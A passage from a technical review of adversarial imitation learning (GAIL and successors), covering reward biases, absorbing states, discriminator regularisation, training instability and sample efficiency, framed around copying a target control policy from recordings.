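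According to the paper, GAIL still gives noticeable rewards for nearly random behaviour, which makes the signal noisy. In the two-state example, the new formula gives a reward of 0.277 for moving in s1 and 0.014 for staying, a ratio of about 20 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for GAIL. With the new formula, however, the copy is no longer guaranteed to be minimising a known divergence.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

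After an episode ends, the reward is effectively zero. If every other reward is positive, ending early lowers the total reward, so the copy learns to keep the episode going whatever the target does.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned the same reward, −log 0.5 = 0.693. With this reward alone and no recordings, the policy reached about a third of the target's return and beat behavioural cloning.

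CartPole is a more extreme case, because its true reward is 1 for every step survived. With a constant discriminator, GAIL's reward is 0.693 times the true reward, so training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the real task. A copier could train a policy that balances the pole perfectly without learning anything from the target. Chen and colleagues tested their copies on CartPole, and the reward they describe, D itself, is never negative. High returns there are therefore weak evidence of extraction, and the case for it has to depend on the comparison of actions.

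The bias discourages faithful copying when the target is imperfect. Suppose the target drops the pole after 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. A perfect imitation earns 0.693 per step, for a discounted total of 43.9. A policy that balances the pole for all 500 steps but looks slightly unlike the target throughout (D = 0.4) earns more, 50.7.

In tasks where the goal should be reached quickly, the same bias causes stalling. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the target goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while the copy returns to the first state once before finishing. The ideal discriminator gives the step back a reward of zero, but repeating the first step earns another 0.693. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the direct route. These figures use natural logarithms, whereas the paper uses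 base 10, which doesn't change the comparison. The direct route has the higher total only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, far lower than normal. When they tested GAIL with this reward on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, it failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

Switching to log D reverses the problem, because every step now gives a negative reward and ending the episode prevents further losses. In CartPole, a perfect copy of a target that balances for 500 steps would score −68.9. A policy that drops the pole after 10 steps would score higher, at −22.0, even if the discriminator assigned a 90% probability at every step that it was not the target. The AIRL reward can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues observe that it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the copy from the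 target, so copies often learn to finish early.

To fix this, they give the end of an episode a learned reward. They add an *absorbing state*, which follows the last real state and then repeats forever. An extra input marks it, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 in all others. The discriminator receives absorbing states from both the target and the copy and scores them like any other state. If both policies end their episodes equally early, D is 0.5 there and ending carries no penalty. If the copy falls over and the target doesn't, D is close to zero in the absorbing state, and the copy keeps receiving that low reward. If the target finishes quickly and the copy stalls, D is high there, so finishing is rewarded.

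Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on five tasks where longer episodes correlate with better behaviour. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other forms, but this advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added. They concluded that much of the learning without absorbing states came from the bias rather than from imitation. With absorbing states, the AIRL form did best whenever the recordings came from a trained policy, and log D was only slightly worse.

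The remedy needs recordings that show how the target's episodes end, which someone with only short clips doesn't have. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that the copier may be unable to modify the environment's interface, and that a single absorbing state represents success and failure the same way in tasks that can end in either. Another option is to make every episode the same length. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* did this for its simulated robots, but not for its games, where fixed-length episodes badly hurt performance.

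### A discriminator stuck near 0.5

If the discriminator outputs about 0.5 for every input, its loss is about 0.69, whether the copy matches the target or the discriminator fails to detect the differences between them.

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) describes what looks like a weak discriminator in GAIL applied to a two-player table game, where magnets under the board drag pegs that hit a ball. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68 with 55–60% accuracy, close to the ideal values in the two-state example, but the copy drifted passively towards the centre and played badly. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output rose steadily as the peg got closer, so it had learned a real feature of the target's play. But the output rose only from 0.50 to 0.52, a difference in reward of about 0.04.

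They warn that this narrow range may not explain the poor play. The target's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second and the copy's could reach 1.0, so the discriminator might have been using speed instead of distance. If so, it used speed poorly, because the trained copy gave commands at its upper or lower limit on 99.65% of steps, and a rule that labelled every command above 0.2 as the copy's would have been right almost every time. One possible cause is that Sohm and colleagues froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the copy's pairs went above 75%, to keep training stable.

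Someone copying a policy can check for a weak discriminator by training a second, larger classifier from scratch on the same recordings and the final copy's rollouts. If the new classifier easily separates the two, the copy's behaviour wasn't close enough to the recordings for a competent discriminator to confuse them.

The copy's success rate can also mislead. *TAD* (2026), a paper on copying robot policies from a teacher's trajectories alone, reports a control run in which random noise replaced the discriminator's reward. Success during rollouts still peaked at 42%. Two versions with a working discriminator scored 26–27% in separate final evaluations, close to the supervised policy they started from. One of those versions included changes that made the discriminator's outputs pile up less at the extremes, but the copy didn't improve. Comparing a peak with final evaluations can't establish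 that noise was better, but the control run does show that a high peak during training isn't enough evidence that imitation worked.

### Memorised recordings and regularisation

A discriminator can also be too strong. Orsini and colleagues gave it 11 trajectories per task and kept every 20th pair, which leaves about 550 pairs if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A neural network can memorise that many, and it then fails like the discriminator with unlimited freedom in the previous section. If D is 0.01 wherever the copy goes, the reward −log(1 − D) is also about 0.01 everywhere and doesn't show the copy how to improve. *NIL* (2025) calls this tendency to overfit quickly a significant drawback of adversarial imitation, and avoids it by dropping the discriminator. Holding back some of the target's recordings exposes the problem, because a discriminator that has memorised its data will score the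 held-back pairs much lower than the ones it trained on.

*Regularisation* means using techniques that discourage memorising. Two of them limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs. A *gradient penalty* adds to the loss if the output is too steep at chosen points on the line between a target pair and a copy pair. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't magnify differences between its inputs. Older techniques from supervised learning include *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen inputs and units during training, and *weight decay*, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

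Orsini and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five were simulated walking and running tasks, and the other five used a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. For the door and the hammer, they had recordings from people as well as from trained policies. They varied more than 50 design choices by drawing random combinations, removed the clearly bad options, and then drew another 25,334 combinations for each task. They scored each agent by its average return over the whole of training, so fast learners did better. They compared the options for each design choice by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other choices.

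Spectral normalisation performed best overall, but the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind. This surprised the researchers who ran the comparison, because they had never seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation. Both needed unusually strong settings, with dropout removing half the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. The discriminator needed no regulariser on the four easiest tasks, but regularisation mattered on the simulated humanoid and the robot hand.

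The discriminator's best *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update, depended on the regulariser. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's best rate. With spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or a gradient penalty, the rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues suspect that learning very slowly is itself a form of regularisation. Small discriminators were enough, and a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task.

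*Normalisation* of the inputs shifts and rescales each observed quantity to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The mean and standard deviation can come from the target's recordings or from the copy's own experience, and the better source also varied by task.

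These rankings don't transfer reliably. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* took its regulariser settings from Orsini and colleagues and applied them to three small video games. GAIL's normalised score was 0.85 with no regulariser and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, the reverse of the earlier ranking. The games have discrete actions, and the copies were trained with PPO, which the main round of Orsini and colleagues' study had left out. Either difference could explain the reversal.

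A copier therefore has to tune these settings for each target, and Orsini and colleagues chose theirs using the true rewards, which an outsider may not see. In their first round, the 90th percentile score across combinations on the humanoid task was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the target. After they removed the bad options, it rose to 0.51. On Hopper, the 90th percentile was 0.99 even in the first round. Guessing the settings might be enough to copy a simple policy but probably not a difficult one.

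### What the discriminator can see

Orsini and colleagues also tried discriminators that were given only states. These did almost as well as those given both states and actions, which is useful to a copier who can film a robot but can't read its motor commands. But the study measured accuracy, in the form of return, and not whether the copy's actions agreed with the target's.

A discriminator can't detect differences in actions or anything else left out of its input. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) scores text with a discriminator whose input is eight measured features, and notes that the type of discriminator determines which differences its reward can detect.

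Single state-action pairs leave out timing. A discriminator that sees one pair at a time cannot distinguish the coin-flipping target of the previous section from the copy that moves with probability 1/11 at every step. A discriminator that sees two consecutive steps can, because the copy sometimes stays and then moves, which the target never does. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, gives its discriminator windows of motion instead of single transitions. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with a squared error, using labels of +1 for reference motion and −1 for the policy's motion. Sohm and colleagues suggest adding past observations to their own discriminator for a similar reason.

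### Diffusion models as discriminators

Several recent methods build the discriminator from a *diffusion model*, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, the copier adds random noise to state-action pairs and the network learns to predict the noise. It predicts more accurately for pairs like those it trained on than for unfamiliar ones, so a smaller error indicates a more typical pair.

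There are two main ways to turn that error into D. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) averages e^(−error) over ten noise levels, so D is close to 1 when the predictions are nearly perfect. DRAIL, a 2024 method, instead gives the network a label, "target" or "copy", and measures the error under each. D is the sigmoid of the "copy" error minus the "target" error. If the "copy" error is 0.9 and the "target" error is 0.4, D is sigmoid(0.5), or 0.62. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which uses DRAIL to train robots, describes DRAIL's reward as more robust than an ordinary discriminator's and less prone to overfitting the demonstrations.

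Li and colleagues also use the diffusion model to generate more data. They keep synthetic pairs whose D is above the average for the real recordings, and train the discriminator on seven synthetic pairs for every real one. On four simulated walking and running tasks, with a single recorded trajectory, their copies beat DRAIL's on all four and beat those of an earlier diffusion method, DiffAIL, on three. The discriminator's total reward per episode correlated with the true return at 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for DiffAIL. Part of that correlation may come from episode length, since both totals grow as an episode gets longer. Their lowest correlation, 0.85, was on HalfCheetah, the only one of the four tasks where a fall doesn't end the episode. The method may also take longer to train.

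These results measure accuracy, and if anything they are discouraging about fidelity. The best returns on Ant and HalfCheetah were 26% higher than those of the recordings, so the copies can't have behaved as the target did. The synthetic pairs may contribute to this difference, because the discriminator treats them as the target's behaviour although the target never produced them.

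## Training the copy against the discriminator

GAIL improves the copy by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the discriminator's scores in place of rewards. The copy's behaviour changes as it learns, so the copier has to keep retraining the discriminator. Most of the practical difficulty of GAIL comes from training two networks that depend on each other.

### One cycle of the algorithm

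Ho and Ermon start both networks with random weights and repeat this cycle:

1. Run the current copy in the environment for a batch of episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator's weights, using the new rollouts and the target's recordings.
3. Give every pair in the rollouts a reward, −log(1 − D), from the updated discriminator.
4. For each action in the rollouts, add up its own reward and the ones that followed, with later ones discounted. This total is an estimate of Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s.
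5. Change the policy's weights so that actions with higher values become more likely, within a limit on how far the policy may change.
6. Throw away the rollouts and start again with the new policy.

Step 5 uses the *policy gradient*, which is the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) over the rollouts. The first factor is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in state s. Q scales that change for every action in the rollouts, so actions with higher values get a larger one.

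Implementations usually add a third network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the value of each state. Subtracting its prediction from Q gives the action's *advantage*, which is positive if the action is better than the copy's average in that state. Using advantages instead of Q makes the gradients less noisy.

### Why the score has to be a reward

When a generative adversarial network makes images, the generator's output goes straight into the discriminator. Backpropagation can then compute the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the generator's weights, and training can use that gradient directly to update them.

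In GAIL, the discriminator's gradient can't be backpropagated to the copy through the environment. A simulator or physical robot takes the copy's action and returns the next state, but no formula for how a slightly different action would have changed that state. In CartPole, the only actions are left and right, so they can't be varied slightly at all. A copier with continuous actions could differentiate D(s, a) with respect to the action alone, but that would capture only the immediate score and miss the later states that the action leads to.

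GAIL therefore rewards the policy for confusing the discriminator, as Kostrikov and colleagues put it, and the policy learns by trial and error which actions earn that reward. Newer methods also work this way. In *ADP*, for example, the discriminator's loss is never backpropagated through the simulator into the walking policy. One way around this is to learn a differentiable model of the environment, which Nir Baram and colleagues combined with GAIL in 2017. Without such a model, the copier needs more rollouts to make up for the missing gradient.

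### The two-state example, continued

In the two-state task, where the target leaves s1 with probability 0.8 and the first copy with 0.5, the discriminator's reward is 0.238 for staying in s1 and 0.729 for everything else. After moving, the copy earns 0.729 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 moving is worth 0.729/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. Staying earns 0.238 and leaves the copy in s1, where it faces the same choice again. The value V of being in s1 satisfies

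V = 0.5 × 7.29 + 0.5 × (0.238 + 0.9 V)

so V is 6.84, and staying is worth 0.238 + 0.9 × 6.84 = 6.40. Moving is worth more, so the policy step makes it more likely.

If the copier froze the discriminator here and trained the policy to completion, the copy would learn to move every time rather than with probability 0.8. Under these fixed rewards, moving is better than staying however often the copy already moves.

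Retraining the discriminator corrects overshooting. Suppose the copy has overshot to 0.9. It now stays in s1 less often than the target does, so the ideal discriminator's reward for staying rises to 1.17. Staying is then worth 7.39 and moving 6.86, so the next policy step brings the copy back towards 0.8. At exactly 0.8, D is 0.5 everywhere and both actions are worth 6.93, so neither is favoured. GAIL therefore alternates between training the two networks and doesn't train either to completion.

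Alternating between policy and discriminator updates can fail to converge if the policy steps are too large. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every action by e^Q and rescales, and the copier retrains the discriminator to its ideal after every step. The probability of moving then goes from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79, and settles at the correct value of 0.80. With steps five times as large (e^(5Q)), it jumps from 0.50 to 0.99, falls below 0.001, and then returns to almost 1, overshooting 0.80 each time and never settling.

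### What TRPO, PPO and the entropy term do

In a real run, the copier has only noisy estimates of values like 7.29 and 6.40, so a large step can also go in the wrong direction. Ho and Ermon therefore use *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states in the rollouts.

Because the cap applies to an average, it allows large changes to decisions the copy rarely makes. If s1 were the only state, a cap of 0.01 would let the probability of moving rise from 0.5 to 0.57 in one step. But the copy spends 82% of its discounted time in s2, where it has no choice, so the averaged cap would allow a rise to 0.66. In 1,000-step episodes, where s1 supplies 0.2% of the copy's pairs, the cap would hardly restrict the change.

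Most later work instead uses PPO, which limits the change in each action's probability separately. In its usual setting, PPO removes the incentive to change a probability by more than 20% of its old value in one update. There would then be no incentive to raise the probability above 0.6, however rarely the copy visits s1. In one comparison, Kostrikov and colleagues found that replacing TRPO with PPO cut the environment steps GAIL needed from about 25 million to about 10 million.

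The entropy term adds λ times −log π(a|s) to each step's reward, so the copy gets a higher reward for choosing actions to which it assigns low probability. This keeps it trying all its actions early in training, when it might otherwise settle on the first one that happened to score well.

The entropy term biases the copy towards randomness. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models the policy and the discriminator as a pair of differential equations. It proves that a perfect copy, with D = 0.5 everywhere, is not an equilibrium when the entropy term is on, even with unlimited data and networks that can represent anything. It is an equilibrium when λ = 0. In the two-state example, when the copy matches the target, the discriminator gives every pair the same reward, so only the entropy term distinguishes the two actions, and it favours staying. With λ = 0.1, the copy settles at a probability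 of about 0.75 for moving. Someone who wants a faithful copy should therefore reduce λ to zero by the end of training.

### Oscillation and collapse

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which uses adversarial training to build simulators, lists three ways such training can become unstable. It can diverge, it can cycle around the solution, or the generator can collapse onto a few behaviours.

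The swings between 0.99 and 0.001 in the example are cycling. Luo and colleagues observed cycling in practice when they ran Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm on five simulated control tasks, with four demonstrations for each. On Reacher, the return kept spiking after the copy had matched the target, and on Walker2d, it oscillated throughout training.

A penalty of (k/2)(D − 0.5)² on the discriminator reduces the oscillations by keeping its output near 0.5. The penalty shrank them by a factor of more than 3 on Walker2d and about 10 on Ant, and on Hopper the copy converged 5 times as fast. By the end of training, the distance between the states that the copy and the target visited was less than half as large as without the penalty on all five tasks.

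The theory doesn't fully explain this success. The flaw that Luo and colleagues proved is in the policy's equation, and correcting it would require the target's action probabilities, which the copier is trying to learn. They therefore changed only the discriminator's objective, which already had the right equilibrium. The entropy term also can't be the only cause of instability, because the two-state example oscillates even with λ = 0. The penalty probably helps because it keeps the rewards from changing abruptly between policy steps.

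Collapse can happen when the target does several things and the copy learns one of them first. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a building by the left door half the time and by the right door the other half, while the copy always uses the left. The ideal discriminator outputs 1/3 for the left door, which gives a reward of 0.41, and would give a very large reward for the right. But the copy is rewarded only for what it does in its rollouts, so if it never tries the right door, it continues to reproduce only half of the target's behaviour. If it does try the right door once and the policy update is too large, it may switch to using only that door, and then cycle between the two.

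### When to stop

When training is unstable, it is important to stop at the right moment, but that moment is hard to recognise for a copier who can't see rewards. In *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020) tuned several imitation methods, then ran the best settings of each for twice as long as the tuning runs. GAIL and two related methods sometimes lost performance they had already reached. Users of these methods stop early to avoid such drops, which requires watching the true return. Chen and colleagues' extraction procedure also requires this.

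The discriminator's loss is no substitute, because a weak discriminator can have the same loss as one facing a perfect copy.

A better measure is the *Wasserstein distance* between the copy's rollouts and the target's recordings, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. It needs no rewards, and unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it falls as the two sets get closer even when they don't overlap. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* used it to rank candidate reward formulas, and someone copying a policy could rank saved versions of the copy in the same way. Luo and colleagues computed the distance from states only, so their version could miss the difference between two policies that visit similar states but act differently in them.

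In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) call the choice of which saved version to keep "blind model selection". They train a network to predict whether one state can follow another in a single step, and reward the copy for reaching states from which it could step back onto the recorded trajectory. This reward correlated strongly with the true reward on their tasks, so they could use it to make the choice.

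That choice favours accuracy over fidelity, because a copy can stay close to the recorded states without making the same decisions as the target. A copier who wants fidelity can hold back some of the recordings and check how much probability each saved version of the copy gives to the target's actions in them. This test needs neither rewards nor further access to the target, but it covers only states that the target visited.

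### Reusing old rollouts

GAIL needs few recordings of the target but many rollouts of the copy. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute much of this inefficiency to step 6 of the cycle. TRPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from the current policy's actions, so the copier has to collect a new batch for every small step. They also say that the policy, critic and discriminator destabilise one another, which forces the steps to be small. In continuous tasks, the policy also wastes some rollouts by sampling actions beyond the robot's limits. The environment clips these actions, and the policy gets no gradient from which to learn the limits.

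*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that an earlier policy took. In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues store every rollout in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. The critic estimates Q(s, a) for individual actions, so old transitions remain useful after the policy changes. The algorithm recalculates the reward for each sampled transition with the latest discriminator. Reusing old transitions cut the number of environment steps by a factor of about 10 on average.

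The discriminator also samples from the buffer, so it compares the target with a mixture of all the copies so far. In principle, the copier should reweight each old pair by how likely the current copy is to produce it. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate, and found the algorithm worked well without them.

The omission can still reduce fidelity. Suppose the buffer in the two-state task contains equal amounts of data from the first copy, which moved with probability 0.5, and from a perfect copy. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.30 for staying in s1 and 0.51 for moving. The perfect copy therefore loses reward because of the first copy's mistakes and learns to move more often than the target. The bias fades as newer rollouts fill the buffer, but it is still a reason to finish training on recent rollouts only.

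Orsini and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning algorithms inside the same imitation framework. PPO, which is nearly on-policy, needed far more environment steps than the off-policy algorithms SAC, TD3 and D4PG, and those three performed about equally well. Their other findings on training the policy were:

- On most tasks, it was best never to delete anything from the replay buffer.
- The discount factor was one of the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked on every task.
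- A larger critic helped considerably, while the size of the policy network made little difference.
- For most batch sizes, training on one batch per environment step gave the best results.

They also found that copies got higher returns when they ran without random noise in their actions. But removing the noise can make a copy much less faithful to the original policy. In the two-state task, for example, a perfect copy run without noise would move every time, which the original policy does not do.

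### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from behavioural cloning, which needs no rollouts, would speed up GAIL considerably. Orsini and colleagues tested this and found very little gain on most tasks. The cloned policy was much better than a random one, but it usually got worse within the first few updates because the critic and discriminator used to train it still had random weights.

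*FAIL* (2026), which applies adversarial imitation to image generation, uses a remedy that fits this diagnosis. It starts from a cloned policy and freezes it while the discriminator trains, so that the first policy update already uses a meaningful reward. It also mixes the demonstrations into the policy's training batches as examples of perfect behaviour. Mixing in demonstrations may not work as well for control tasks. Orsini and colleagues saw only minor gains from it, and on the humanoid, even one of the target's transitions for every 256 of the copy's significantly hurt performance. They suspect that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and so gives those transitions too high a reward.

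Starting from a cloned policy seems to help most when the reward gives little guidance early in training. Sohm and colleagues trained policies for their table game with PPO on the game's own rewards, five times from random weights and five times from a cloned policy. When only goals earned a reward, two of the five policies trained from random weights steered the peg into their own goal in about half of all episodes, while none of those trained from a cloned policy did so in more than 24%. With a more detailed reward, starting from a cloned policy had no detectable effect. GAIL's discriminator gives a reward at every step, so a cloned start probably adds little once the discriminator has learned something useful.

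### Removing part of the system

Another response to instability is to train fewer networks. Barde and colleagues remove the reinforcement learning step altogether by building the policy into the discriminator. Their discriminator judges whole trajectories with the formula

D(τ) = q_new(τ) / (q_new(τ) + q_copy(τ))

where q(τ) is the product of the probabilities that a policy gives to the actions in trajectory τ. The environment's own probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel. The current copy is fixed and known, which leaves the new policy as the only thing to train. The copier adjusts it until D separates the target's trajectories from the copy's as well as possible, and then makes it the next copy.

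In the two-state task, the target leaves s1 at the first step with probability 0.8 and the copy with probability 0.5, so the ideal D for a trajectory that leaves at the first step is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615. The only new policy that produces this value leaves s1 with probability 0.8. One perfectly trained discriminator is therefore enough to recover the target without estimating long-run values or overshooting.

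Training takes many rounds with real networks and limited data. The full-trajectory version did badly on simulated walking tasks, where episodes are long or vary in length and each update needs several of them. Versions that classify short windows or single steps worked well on those tasks. The single-step version assumes that the copy already visits each state as often as the target does, which is false until training has succeeded. In the two-state task, the first round of the single-step version would give about 0.84 instead of 0.80.

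Barde and colleagues' method matched or beat earlier methods on all but one task, and on the simpler tasks its copies didn't get worse after reaching the target's performance. GAIL needed extensive tuning on the walking tasks and still gave inconsistent results. Their method reduces the computing and tuning needed but requires the same access, because the copier still has to run each new policy in the environment.

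Sen and Bhatnagar instead remove the discriminator and use the network that estimates long-run values in its place. Their reward is the logarithm of a score that training pushes towards 1 on the target's pairs and towards 0.5 on all other pairs. They use 0.5 because pushing the score to 0 would make the penalty infinite. They also add a replay buffer and a second value network for stability, and report that their copies need fewer environment steps to match the target.

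### Current practice

Off-policy training needs fewer environment steps, but much recent work still uses PPO, an on-policy method. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, *ADP* and Sohm and colleagues all use it, although *ADP* keeps a replay buffer for its discriminator.

The likely reason is that simulated steps have become very fast. The simulator that Sohm and colleagues use can run 20 million PPO steps in about 12 minutes on a single graphics card. Their physical table runs at 50 steps per second, so the same amount of practice would take 4.6 days of continuous play. Someone with a fast simulator can therefore throw rollouts away, but someone who has to train the copy on a real machine needs an off-policy method.

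Unstable training remains an unsolved problem. Methods that avoid adversarial training, such as ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, have had mixed results, and adversarial methods often do as well or better. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* used automated search to find a reward formula that produced more decisive policies than GAIL's formula on HalfCheetah, and also did better when A2C replaced PPO on a small video game. On three such games, however, it beat GAIL's formula under only three of five discriminator settings, and did worse when the discriminator had no regulariser.

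## How much behaviour and practice a copy needs

The copier needs recordings of the target and may also need practice, meaning steps the copy takes in the environment during training. Behavioural cloning uses only recordings. GAIL needs fewer recordings than behavioural cloning does on most of the tasks researchers have tried, but it also needs a lot of practice, often millions of steps.

### Compounding error

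Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the target earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a cloned policy makes a mistake once in every 1,000 steps. A mistake takes the copy into a state that the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it never recovers and earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The chance of a mistake during the episode is about 10%. A mistake at the first step loses all 100 points of reward and one at the last step loses 1, so a mistake loses about 50 points on average. The expected loss per episode is therefore about 5 points out of 100.

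Doubling the length of the episode doubles both the chance of a mistake and its average cost, so the expected loss roughly quadruples, to 19 steps out of 200. In a 1,000-step episode, the expected loss is 368 steps. If the copy recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose 0.1 steps in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A cloned policy's loss therefore depends on how easily it can recover in its environment as well as how often it errs.

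GAIL reduces this problem because, during practice, the copy reaches the states its own mistakes lead to. When a walking robot starts to topple, the discriminator can distinguish its position from those in the target's recordings, and the resulting low reward trains the copy to avoid that position or recover from it. The copy still doesn't learn what the target would do there, because the recordings don't show it.

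### Ho and Ermon's experiments

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated tasks. Three are classic control problems: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Mountain Car (rocking an underpowered car out of a valley). The other six use the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a given point, and in the other five, including Humanoid, a body has to run or walk. The state ranges from two numbers in Mountain Car to 376 in Humanoid.

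Ho and Ermon's "experts" were policies trained with TRPO, so the standard benchmark for imitation learning already measures policy copying. However, it scores copies on return, not on whether their actions match the target's.

Each recorded trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. For cloning, Ho and Ermon trained on 70% of the pairs and ended training when the error on the other 30% stopped falling. Both methods used the same policy network. The table gives the average return for each number of trajectories, in order.

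| Task | Trajectories | Target | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL's practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 / 4 / 7 / 10 | 200 | 72 / 169 / 189 / 177 | 200 / 200 / 200 / 200 | 1.5 million |
| Acrobot | 1 / 4 / 7 / 10 | −75 | −131 / −93 / −97 / −95 | −77 / −83 / −83 / −79 | 1.5 million |
| Mountain Car | 1 / 4 / 7 / 10 | −99 | −137 / −133 / −127 / −123 | −102 / −101 / −100 / −101 | 1.5 million |
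| Reacher | 4 / 11 / 18 | −4.1 | −11.0 / −6.2 / −4.8 | −67.2 / −6.1 / −8.3 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 4,463 | −494 / 638 / 2,705 / 3,719 | 4,516 / 4,281 / 4,749 / 4,840 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 3,571 | 51 / 1,026 / 1,949 / 3,384 | 3,614 / 3,615 / 3,601 / 3,561 | 25 million |
| Walker | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 6,717 | 32 / 5,947 / 1,264 / 1,599 | 4,878 / 6,850 / 6,965 / 6,832 | 25 million |
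| Ant | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 4,228 | 1,612 / 3,066 / 2,597 / 3,236 | 3,187 / 3,307 / 3,034 / 4,133 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 / 160 / 240 | 9,575 | 1,397 / 3,655 / 5,661 | 10,201 / 10,120 / 10,362 | 75 million |

GAIL beat cloning at every dataset size on every task except Reacher. The difference was largest on HalfCheetah, where GAIL matched the target with four trajectories, while the cloned policy scored below the −282 that random actions get. Cloning usually improved with more data, but on Walker its return fell from 5,947 with 11 trajectories to 1,264 with 18. A single unlucky training run could explain the fall, because Ho and Ermon apparently tested only one policy per dataset on the larger tasks, whereas they averaged over seven separately trained policies on the classic tasks and Reacher.

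Part of GAIL's success with so little data probably comes from its reward's bias towards long episodes, not from imitation. That bias alone is enough to learn CartPole, and it helps on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode. It can't help on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, and it discourages success on Acrobot and Mountain Car, where succeeding ends the episode. GAIL still came close to the target on these last three tasks, which is better evidence that a few recordings can be enough.

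On Reacher, cloning clearly beat GAIL with 4 and 18 trajectories, and the two were about equal with 11. With 4, GAIL's copies did worse than random actions, which score −43.2. Adding a small entropy term (λ = 0.001) raised their return from −67.2 to −32.4, still far below cloning's −11.0. One reviewer of the Ho and Ermon paper complained that it offered a partial fix but no explanation. GAIL may struggle because the point to touch changes from episode to episode. Four trajectories show only four such points, so the discriminator may learn to recognise the points, which the copy can't control. Reacher's episodes are also short, so a cloned policy's mistakes have little time to compound.

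GAIL needs few recordings but a lot of practice. On HalfCheetah, the smallest dataset held about 200 state-action pairs, and the copy took 25 million practice steps, or about 125,000 for each recorded pair. Another reviewer called the need for so much practice the method's major limitation and asked for more emphasis on it. The published paper gives the amounts in an appendix.

### Why episode length matters less to GAIL

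Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, gave a theoretical explanation for GAIL's advantage with few recordings. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards between −R_max and R_max. They measure the length of a task by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. For a cloned policy, the shortfall in return is at most

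2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target's action probabilities and the copy's, in the states that the target visits. They also give a three-state task in which the shortfall really does grow with the square of the horizon. For GAIL, the shortfall is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ), where ε is now the divergence between the two occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000 for cloning and 100 for GAIL, apart from constants.

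This comparison overstates GAIL's advantage, because the two ε's measure different things. In the 100-step example, the cloned policy errs on 0.1% of steps, which cloning's ε reflects, but spends about 5% of its time in states that the target never visits, which GAIL's ε reflects. GAIL's multiplier is smaller partly because its ε already includes the compounding of errors. The bound helps only if training brings the occupancy measures close together, which takes practice and doesn't always work. Xu and colleagues state the same condition and caution that their result doesn't mean GAIL is better overall.

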